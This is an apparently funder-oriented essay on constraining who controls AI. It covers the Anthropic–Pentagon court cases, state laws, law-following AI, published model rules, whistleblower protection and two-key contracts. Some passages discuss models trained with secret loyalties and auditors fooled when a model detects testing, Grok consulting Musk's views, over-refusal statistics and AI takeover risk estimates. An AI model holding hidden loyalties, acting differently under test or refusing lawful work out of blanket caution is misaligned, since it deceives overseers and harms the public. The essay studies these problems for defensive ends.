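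State laws also face federal opposition, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FTC is not a fully independent alternative, because Trump dismissed both of its Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Its inquiry could still be thorough, but a company on good terms with the president has less to fear from it than one that has quarrelled with him.

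### Promises without penalties

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could learn much more than a regulator who reads a report 15 days after an incident, so the promises address the lack of information that makes many oversight bodies ineffective. They do much less to ensure that a company faces consequences, because an evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company, and perhaps the public if the contract allows, but cannot order anyone to stop.

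On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The voluntary accord has no legal force, and a board committee can do little to restrain a chief executive who can replace the board.

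Companies have dropped such promises before, as OpenAI did with its pledge of computing power for alignment research. A promise is harder to drop if the law penalizes breaking it. California lets developers write their own safety plans but can fine a large developer that breaks its plan. The developer may still weaken the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. If a large developer included its promise about outside evaluators in the plan, it could not stop using them without disclosing the change or risking a fine.

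### The Pentagon and Anthropic

These laws and promises are meant to restrain companies. In 2026, Anthropic tried to restrain the US government by insisting on more limits than the law sets on how the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) could use its AI model Claude.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this. It couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, or alter a model or switch it off after handing it over.

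In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. It did not object to military work in general, and Amodei (2026) said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks.

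On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Some agencies began cutting off access that day.

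The formal letter that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Anthropic still sued, and in March Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. On 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims.

She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had used a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. His department's whole case for treating Anthropic as such an adversary was a four-page memorandum by an under secretary, Emil Michael. The morning after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

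By then the government had obeyed Lin's earlier order for more than five months, so in this case a court did restrain an administration that strongly disagreed with it. Trump was not a party to the case, and her order applied to the agencies that had carried out his instructions. Restraining a president this way depends on officials being willing to obey a judge over him.

### A second court disagrees

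Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under another law. Anthropic (2026) challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, with much less success. In April the court refused to suspend it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military gets vital AI during a conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges questioned at a hearing in May whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

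Those two, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the department on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but said the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the majority found Hegseth had broken neither the statute nor the Constitution. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented.

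The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, though the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

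The courts disagreed partly about how much a supplier can change a model. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot change a model it has delivered, and that the department and its cloud providers test every new model before using it. Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models. Both can be true, because a supplier that can't change a delivered model can still train new restrictions into the next one. In that case, the department's fear is reasonable only if its tests might miss those restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's file that explained why the tests would be inadequate.

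### What the case left undecided

Hegseth's best argument was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the point more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the armed forces face when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Lazar's complaint that Apple and Google made a choice belonging to democratic governments could apply to Anthropic too.

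However, Anthropic refused to sell something, which is different from taking over the decision. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Lin agreed that he was free to use them. Hegseth went further when he tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic. If a government can do that to any company that objects in public, fewer companies will object.

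Neither court ruled on whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or to kill without human control. A complete victory for Anthropic would protect its right to criticise the department and refuse a contract, but it would do very little for a citizen worried about surveillance, because the department could buy a similar model from a less demanding company. Anthropic's two restrictions were just contract terms, and only Congress or a court applying the Constitution can impose a limit that binds the department whichever supplier it uses.

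Some suppliers also advise the department. On 30 September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology that Musk helps lead. Three watchdog groups have sued, arguing that the panel breaks a law requiring many federal advisory committees to hold public meetings, open their records and have a balanced membership. On 23 November a judge called its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered everyone involved to preserve their messages, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The order preserves evidence for the lawsuit but doesn't require the panel to open its meetings.

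### Too little knowledge or too little will

Research could help a great deal if these checks are weak because nobody knows how to build better ones, but it may change nothing if the people who could strengthen them don't want to.

Much of the evidence points to a lack of will. Investors buy Meta's stock even though everyone involved understands how Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares work. California's legislators did not need research to know that $1 million is a small sum to a company worth hundreds of billions. Congress requires many advisory committees to meet in public, but the Pentagon set up a panel that meets in private. Hegseth's department conceded that it made procedural errors when it designated Anthropic, although the procedure was already written down.

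Other failures came more from a lack of knowledge. OpenAI's directors wanted to remove Altman and legally could, but they had not worked out how to keep the staff, money and computers while doing so. Researchers could study that problem and write better rules for the next board, such as guaranteeing that the employees' share sale goes ahead whoever is in charge. The dispute over Claude was also partly about a technical question neither side could settle: whether a buyer can test a model well enough to rule out hidden refusals. A reliable test would have made it easier to tell a reasonable fear from a pretext. It would also have left judges who defer to the executive on national security with fewer questions to leave to its judgment.

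California's experience suggests that knowledge can sometimes create political will. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. The industry had lobbied hard against it, but he also complained that it was not based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and he asked a group of academics to advise him. They published their report in June 2025, the legislature drew on it, and that September he signed the present law. The report made it easier for him to sign a bill, but this one did not require audits and gave the companies much less to fear.

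## Whether more research would produce working constraints

California's legislators had the report that Newsom commissioned and still left out the audits. A funder can pay for reports like that one fairly easily, but it is harder to produce a constraint, which exists only once some executive or official can no longer do something harmful. 80,000 Hours lists measures that might achieve this, but says it isn't clear how much of the problem they would solve even if everyone adopted all of them. Many of these measures also need the consent of the people they would restrain.

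### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues want designers to build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions) that refuse illegal orders even when obeying would benefit whoever gave them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates and examines their proposal, traces it to the law of agency. That law assumes human agents have duties of their own, so a driver who robs a bank on his employer's orders is still guilty of robbery. This stops employers from profiting by crimes they commit through other people. An AI agent has no such duties and can't go to prison, which makes it useful to anyone planning something a human employee would refuse to do.

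Suppose a governor tells the AI system that maintains his state's electoral roll to delete every voter in three districts that oppose him. The system checks the election law, which requires officials to write to voters before removing them. It refuses the order and reports it to the election commission. The governor then has to find a human official willing to break the law, as he would have had to before automation.

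Today's agents are not that reliable. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to put finishing a task ahead of legal limits. Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) designed a similar test for European law, *EU-Agent-Bench*. They give an agent an innocent request that it could fulfil illegally, then compare its actions with a list of rules backed by legal citations. They also test whether it helps to show the agent the relevant law and tell it to comply, which any ministry could do cheaply. Neither test covers the governor's case, in which the person giving the orders wants the law broken.

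A third test, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It gave 24 models, half American and half Chinese, 576 requests about power. On average, the models refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user would gain power without anyone else losing it, and 23.6 per cent of those in which the user would take it from someone else. The refusal rate for the second kind rose from 13.8 per cent when one person would lose power to 41.3 per cent when a whole society would.

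These figures don't mean that the models would help with most coups, because the requests never said how the user planned to gain power, and many ways of doing so are legal. The models also refused 20.3 per cent of control requests that had nothing to do with power, so some of the refusals may reflect general caution. But refusals of these requests did not rise with the number of people affected, which suggests that the models do respond to the scale of a power grab.

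Models were only slightly more likely to refuse users who already held a dominant position, and the difference appeared only when Martorell and colleagues pooled all the power requests. The average refusal rate on those requests ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 per cent, depending on the model. A ruler whose requests were refused could therefore switch to a supplier whose model refused less often, unless the law restricted what the government may buy. Each test was a single message to a model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so an AI agent that has worked in a ministry for months might behave differently.

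Refusals can also protect a ruler, and a system that faithfully follows a dictatorship's laws will help to enforce the dictatorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese-developed models refused 42 per cent of anti-government requests even when these had little potential to mobilise anyone. Confusion doesn't seem to explain the refusals. When asked to classify such criticism instead of responding to it, the three models that completed the task classified it correctly, as non-mobilising, 95.2 per cent of the time.

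Laws also have gaps. Davidson thinks an army of robots loyal only to the president might be legal in the United States, in which case a law-following robot would have no reason to object. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* adds that many laws depend on what a person intended, which is hard to apply to a machine. It also says that conduct that is harmless in humans may do damage when AI agents do it at great speed and scale. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes legal alignment as an emerging field with no established methods.

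Adoption depends on at least the developer, who has to train the system to refuse, and the buyer, who has to leave that training alone. A defence ministry with its own copy of a model might be able to train the refusals away. A legislature could make law-following a condition of the ministry's budget and have an auditor compare the model in use with a sealed copy. This is stronger than relying on the developer's good intentions.

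### Publishing the rules for a model

Developers write documents that specify how their models should behave. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If such a document is public, lawyers and engineers at rival companies can search it for loopholes, and testers can check whether the model follows it. An executive who wanted the model to favour him would have to publish that instruction or hide it.

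xAI's experience shows both the use and the limits of publication. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and began publishing them. Outsiders could then have spotted another change of that kind. Two months later, users found that a new version, Grok 4, consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and said that it arose from what the model knew about its own origins. If so, reading the instructions would not have revealed it, but watching the model did.

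Publishing a model's rules takes little effort, and several developers already do it, so this is one of the easier measures to extend. But the published documents usually leave out the systems that matter most to someone worried about a coup. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A legislature could require confidential review of the rules for military and internal models, and researchers could help by working out who should review them.

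### Audits for secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that public scrutiny and market pressure might deal with loyalties that a developer admits to, but that hidden ones need technical solutions. Researchers have already trained small models with narrow secret loyalties, and auditors who could only question those models could not reliably tell them from ordinary ones. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* leaves open whether current methods could produce a model with a broad loyalty, one that would look for chances to help its master in whatever the model was doing.

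Defenders may therefore have some time before they face broad loyalties. They also have an advantage over people looking for misalignment in general, because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular. Auditors can list likely beneficiaries and compare how a model treats each of them with how it treats similar people. The comparison is harder if the model detects that it is being tested, and an auditor who looks inside the model still has to distinguish loyalty to a chief executive from ordinary knowledge about him.

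False alarms could give an executive an excuse to ignore even a good audit. Suppose that one model in 100 has a secret loyalty, and that an audit catches 80 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 models, it would flag eight with secret loyalties and about 50 without, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. An executive could dismiss any alarm as probably false and usually be right. Someone the executive can't fire therefore needs the power to order a second, more thorough examination and to delay the model's release until it is finished.

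*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against hidden tampering, lists hostile states, terrorists, misaligned AI and insiders as possible attackers. It assumes that insiders have only their own access and skills and will face prosecution if caught. But an executive may be able to order other people to help and then decide whether the company calls the police. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* comes closer to addressing this problem by recommending that developers trust nobody automatically, including executives, when controlling access to the training process. It also recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers and get their testing tools from somewhere other than the companies they are testing.

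Developers have commercial and security reasons to adopt many of these controls, because a foreign spy could also plant a loyalty in a model. But they have less reason to apply the controls to their own chief executives.

### Staff, records and contracts

Employees often know what their employer is hiding. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed about 17 per cent of them. Most of the employees the study could identify said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties cut. In health care cases, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees had exposed 41 per cent of the frauds. Money seems to increase reporting, though other differences between health care and other industries might explain part of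 the gap.

An AI whistleblower law could copy this design, paying for information about secret model changes and letting staff take evidence to a regulator without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Legislators could pass it without the AI companies' consent. California already protects some employees, and in May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect people who report AI dangers. Such a law depends on human staff, and a company that replaces its engineers with AI has fewer people who could report anything, so the protection would be most useful in the next few years.

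Disclosing who uses which capabilities would reduce that dependence. A developer could log who directed its strongest models, how much computing power they used and whether anyone had switched off the safeguards. The public might see totals, while directors and an outside inspector saw the names. An executive might keep his own project out of the log, but the inspector could compare the logged use with the total used in the company's data centres and ask the company to explain any large gap. This check would catch a project that used a lot of computing power more easily than one that involved asking a model a few well-chosen questions.

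Companies already disclose different amounts to different people. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) and gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least several hundred people could therefore notice if the company abandoned a plan. But a roadmap lists what a company intends to do about safety, so a trustee would not learn from it if the chief executive had used an unrestricted model.

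Contracts between governments and developers could also prevent either side from gaining sole control. Suppose a defence ministry buys an AI system to manage its transport. The contract requires two digital keys to change the system's instructions, one held by the ministry and the other by an inspector who answers to parliament. The supplier can prepare repairs but can't install them alone. A second supplier keeps a replacement ready, so neither company can threaten to withdraw. A minister who wanted to move troops into the capital illegally would need the inspector's help to remove the safeguards, but could still give orders that the existing instructions allowed.

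Banks and weapons units have long used two-person rules, but engineers would still have to find out whether the arrangement works in an emergency, when someone may need to change the system in minutes. The harder problem is that ministers and suppliers both like flexibility, and the dispute over Claude shows how strongly a defence department can object to a supplier's limits. A department might object less to a limit that parliament imposed, since it could no longer complain that a company was deciding military policy.

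### When companies asked the public

If the public helped write an AI system's rules, its owners would have less control over them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and suggest their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on a website called Polis. The organisers removed some statements, merged duplicates and turned the popular ones into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people.

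Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people rated them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion. The experiment showed that public input can shape a model without making it worse.

Anthropic chose the opening statements, decided how to turn the participants' votes into rules and kept the right to ignore the results. It later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, but the public could not have forced Anthropic to add the principle or to keep it.

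OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, also in 2023, gave $100,000 each to ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. One team asked 500 Americans what values a chatbot should draw on in difficult conversations, such as one with a girl considering an abortion. It then asked them which values were wiser. About 89 per cent thought the result was fair even if their own value did not win. OpenAI had said from the start that the experiments would not bind its decisions, at least for now. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people about its rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules, but OpenAI again decided which changes to make.

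Aviv Ovadya and his colleagues designed the Democracy Levels framework (2024) to show this difference. It ranks organisations by how much authority they have transferred to a democratic process. At the lowest level a company decides alone, slightly higher it consults people, and at the higher levels the democratic process makes decisions that the company must carry out. The experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI belong near the bottom. A company could move up by signing a binding contract to adopt whatever a citizens' panel decided on one narrow question, such as whether its chatbot may write personalised political advertisements.

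Public input has had more effect where the organiser could make law. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and selected 447 people to discuss online deception, including scam advertisements with faked celebrities. Many wanted platforms to be responsible for the advertisements they carried. That summer the legislature passed an anti-fraud law imposing duties on platforms. The law might have passed anyway, since scams were already a major political issue in Taiwan, and the 447 had no veto over it. Even so, the government had the power to make their advice binding on platforms it did not run.

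Researchers now know a fair amount about collecting opinions from a thousand people, but much less about getting a company to accept an answer it dislikes. Another round of consultation would therefore add little unless the organisers had first agreed to let participants make some decision.

### Whether ideas or adoption are scarcer

Some campaigners think the field already has more ideas than it can use. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He worked from job titles on public websites, kept the list of names private, and left out government staff, most professors and his own organisation. He had an interest in the result because his group was running out of money and struggling to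 raise more, but even if his count was far off, researchers would still greatly outnumber advocates.

Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters. He argues that a building site with 1,000 workers needs a surveyor, but two people building a house should both pick up hammers. He met staff from at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers, a fact that required no new theory to explain.

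The comparison undervalues some research, because fifty state legislatures can copy the same draft bill, whereas a surveyor's plan is useful on only one site. Green-Lowe himself wants perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the field to draft laws, contracts and treaties. He mainly objects to papers that classify risks or comment on policies nobody has drafted.

The head of a French AI safety think tank made a similar argument in 2026, citing scores from SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. The top company scored 35 per cent. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59 per cent, so the top company could gain 24 points without any new ideas. The remaining 41 points are for things that no developer does, and the rating doesn't show whether anyone knows how to do them.

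He also cites Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated the risk of AI takeover under different levels of political effort. In "Plan D", which is close to the present situation, perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place, and the risk is about 45 per cent. In "Plan A", governments agree and enforce a strong international deal and slow development down, and the risk falls to about 7 per cent, a reduction of 84 per cent. Greenblatt has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19 per cent, which makes the reduction 58 per cent.

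These numbers rest on his judgement about imagined scenarios, since neither plan has been carried out. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that he came second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest on forecasting AI. But the contest covered only predictions that could be checked within a year, so his result is only weak evidence that his estimates of the chance of AI takeover are accurate.

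The estimate also compares two worlds, while a donor has to decide how to use some extra money. If a campaign raised the chance of moving from Plan D to Plan A by one percentage point, it would reduce the takeover risk by 0.38 points on Greenblatt's first figures and 0.26 on his later ones. Either would be an enormous achievement for a charity, but the estimate doesn't cover what such a campaign would cost or whether it would work. Part of the benefit comes from engineers using the extra time well, so advocates can't claim all of it. The estimate is also only about AI takeover, so it leaves out the possibility that an agreement strong enough to stop AI companies would give some officials too much power.

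AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Greenblatt helped write, shows why advocates need designs. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and works out step by step how they might do so. A reader praised the detail but thought the scenario left its political assumptions unstated. He asked why a government that came to fear AI companies wouldn't simply take them over. A takeover would replace one group of controllers with another, so an advocate who persuaded a president to act without having an answer might regret it.

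The think-tank head accepts part of this reply. He says advocacy goes wrong mainly when it raises awareness without making specific requests, and he wants research that turns political will into legal requirements. But he thinks the field already has many clear requests. It does for whistleblower protection and for publishing models' rules, where a good lobbyist would probably now achieve more than another scholar. The requests for loyalty audits and two-key contracts aren't clear yet, and an advocate who persuaded Congress to require loyalty audits would have trouble saying what counts as passing one.

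Advocates for these measures risk making a minister want an obedient AI workforce when they explain how it could free him from his critics. Advocacy for AI safety in general does not have this problem, because a minister who fears runaway AI has an obvious reason to restrain it. Advocates might do better with people who would lose from such a workforce, including opposition parties, judges and the minister's ambitious colleagues.

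### How fast the field could absorb money

A field with a few dozen people can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars well next year. Between 2022 and 2025, the non-technical AI safety workforce grew by roughly 71 per cent a year. If research on who controls AI started with 45 people and grew as quickly, it would have about 77 people after one year, 130 after two and 225 after three. At an invented cost of $250,000 per person a year, it could spend about $19 million a year after one year, $33 million after two and $56 million after three. At that cost, spending $200 million a year would take 800 people.

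Some kinds of work could grow faster than that. Alignment researchers already have most of the skills for loyalty audits, and a grant can immediately buy the computing power the audits need. Law professors can draft a whistleblower bill without years of retraining. The large number of applications to OpenAI's programme suggests that public-input research could also have used more money, though many of the applicants may have been weak. The companies' unwillingness to give up decisions has since hindered that work.

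Other work can't be hurried. Few people understand both AI and how an army buys software, and a ministry won't show its contracts to a new research group. 80,000 Hours' warnings about publicity also apply, since rapid expansion would bring in people who haven't learned which details to keep private. A funder could still make long commitments early, because a professor is more likely to change subjects for a five-year post than for a three-month grant.

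### What a funder could observe within two years

A funder can check whether a proposed constraint works in tests and whether anyone has agreed to be bound by it, but nobody will be able to count the coups that the research prevented.

| Line of work | Encouraging result | Discouraging result |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Refusals hold up when a superior insists, in cases the developer hasn't seen, and a government writes the requirement into a contract | Refusals disappear under pressure or after the buyer retrains the model |
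| Review of models' rules | A developer closes a loophole that outsiders found, including in the rules for a restricted model | Developers publish more pages but exempt their strongest systems |
| Loyalty audits | Auditors find most of the loyalties that a separate team planted, with few false alarms | Auditors succeed only when they know how the other team planted them |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff use the new channel and keep their jobs | Staff who report a problem still lose their jobs |
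| Disclosure of use | An inspector can match the log to the company's total computing use | The company summarises its own use and nobody can check it |
| Contract terms | A ministry and a supplier sign terms that neither can change alone | Both praise the idea and sign nothing |
| Public input | A company carries out a decision it had opposed | A company adopts only what it already wanted |

Some of these results would be ambiguous. If nobody uses a whistleblower channel, the company may have behaved well or its staff may be afraid, and an anonymous survey could help tell which. A government might sign a good contract for reasons unrelated to the research. The funder could ask the officials which documents they used and look for phrases from a grantee's draft in the final text.

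Tests that anyone can repeat are particularly useful. Martorell and colleagues plan to release their requests and code, so a funder could run the same test on new models in 2028 and see whether they refused to help with large power grabs more often. But a developer could train a model to pass a published test, or raise its score by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Testers would need some unpublished requests, and some lawful ones that a good model should accept, such as a request for help organising a petition.

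Dated targets would help too. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, a world-class internal team to attack its own safeguards, and that it marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026. Outsiders can see that it met the deadline, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result. A funder using this format would do better to have someone else judge whether a grantee had succeeded, and to agree with the grantee before the first payment which results would end the grant.
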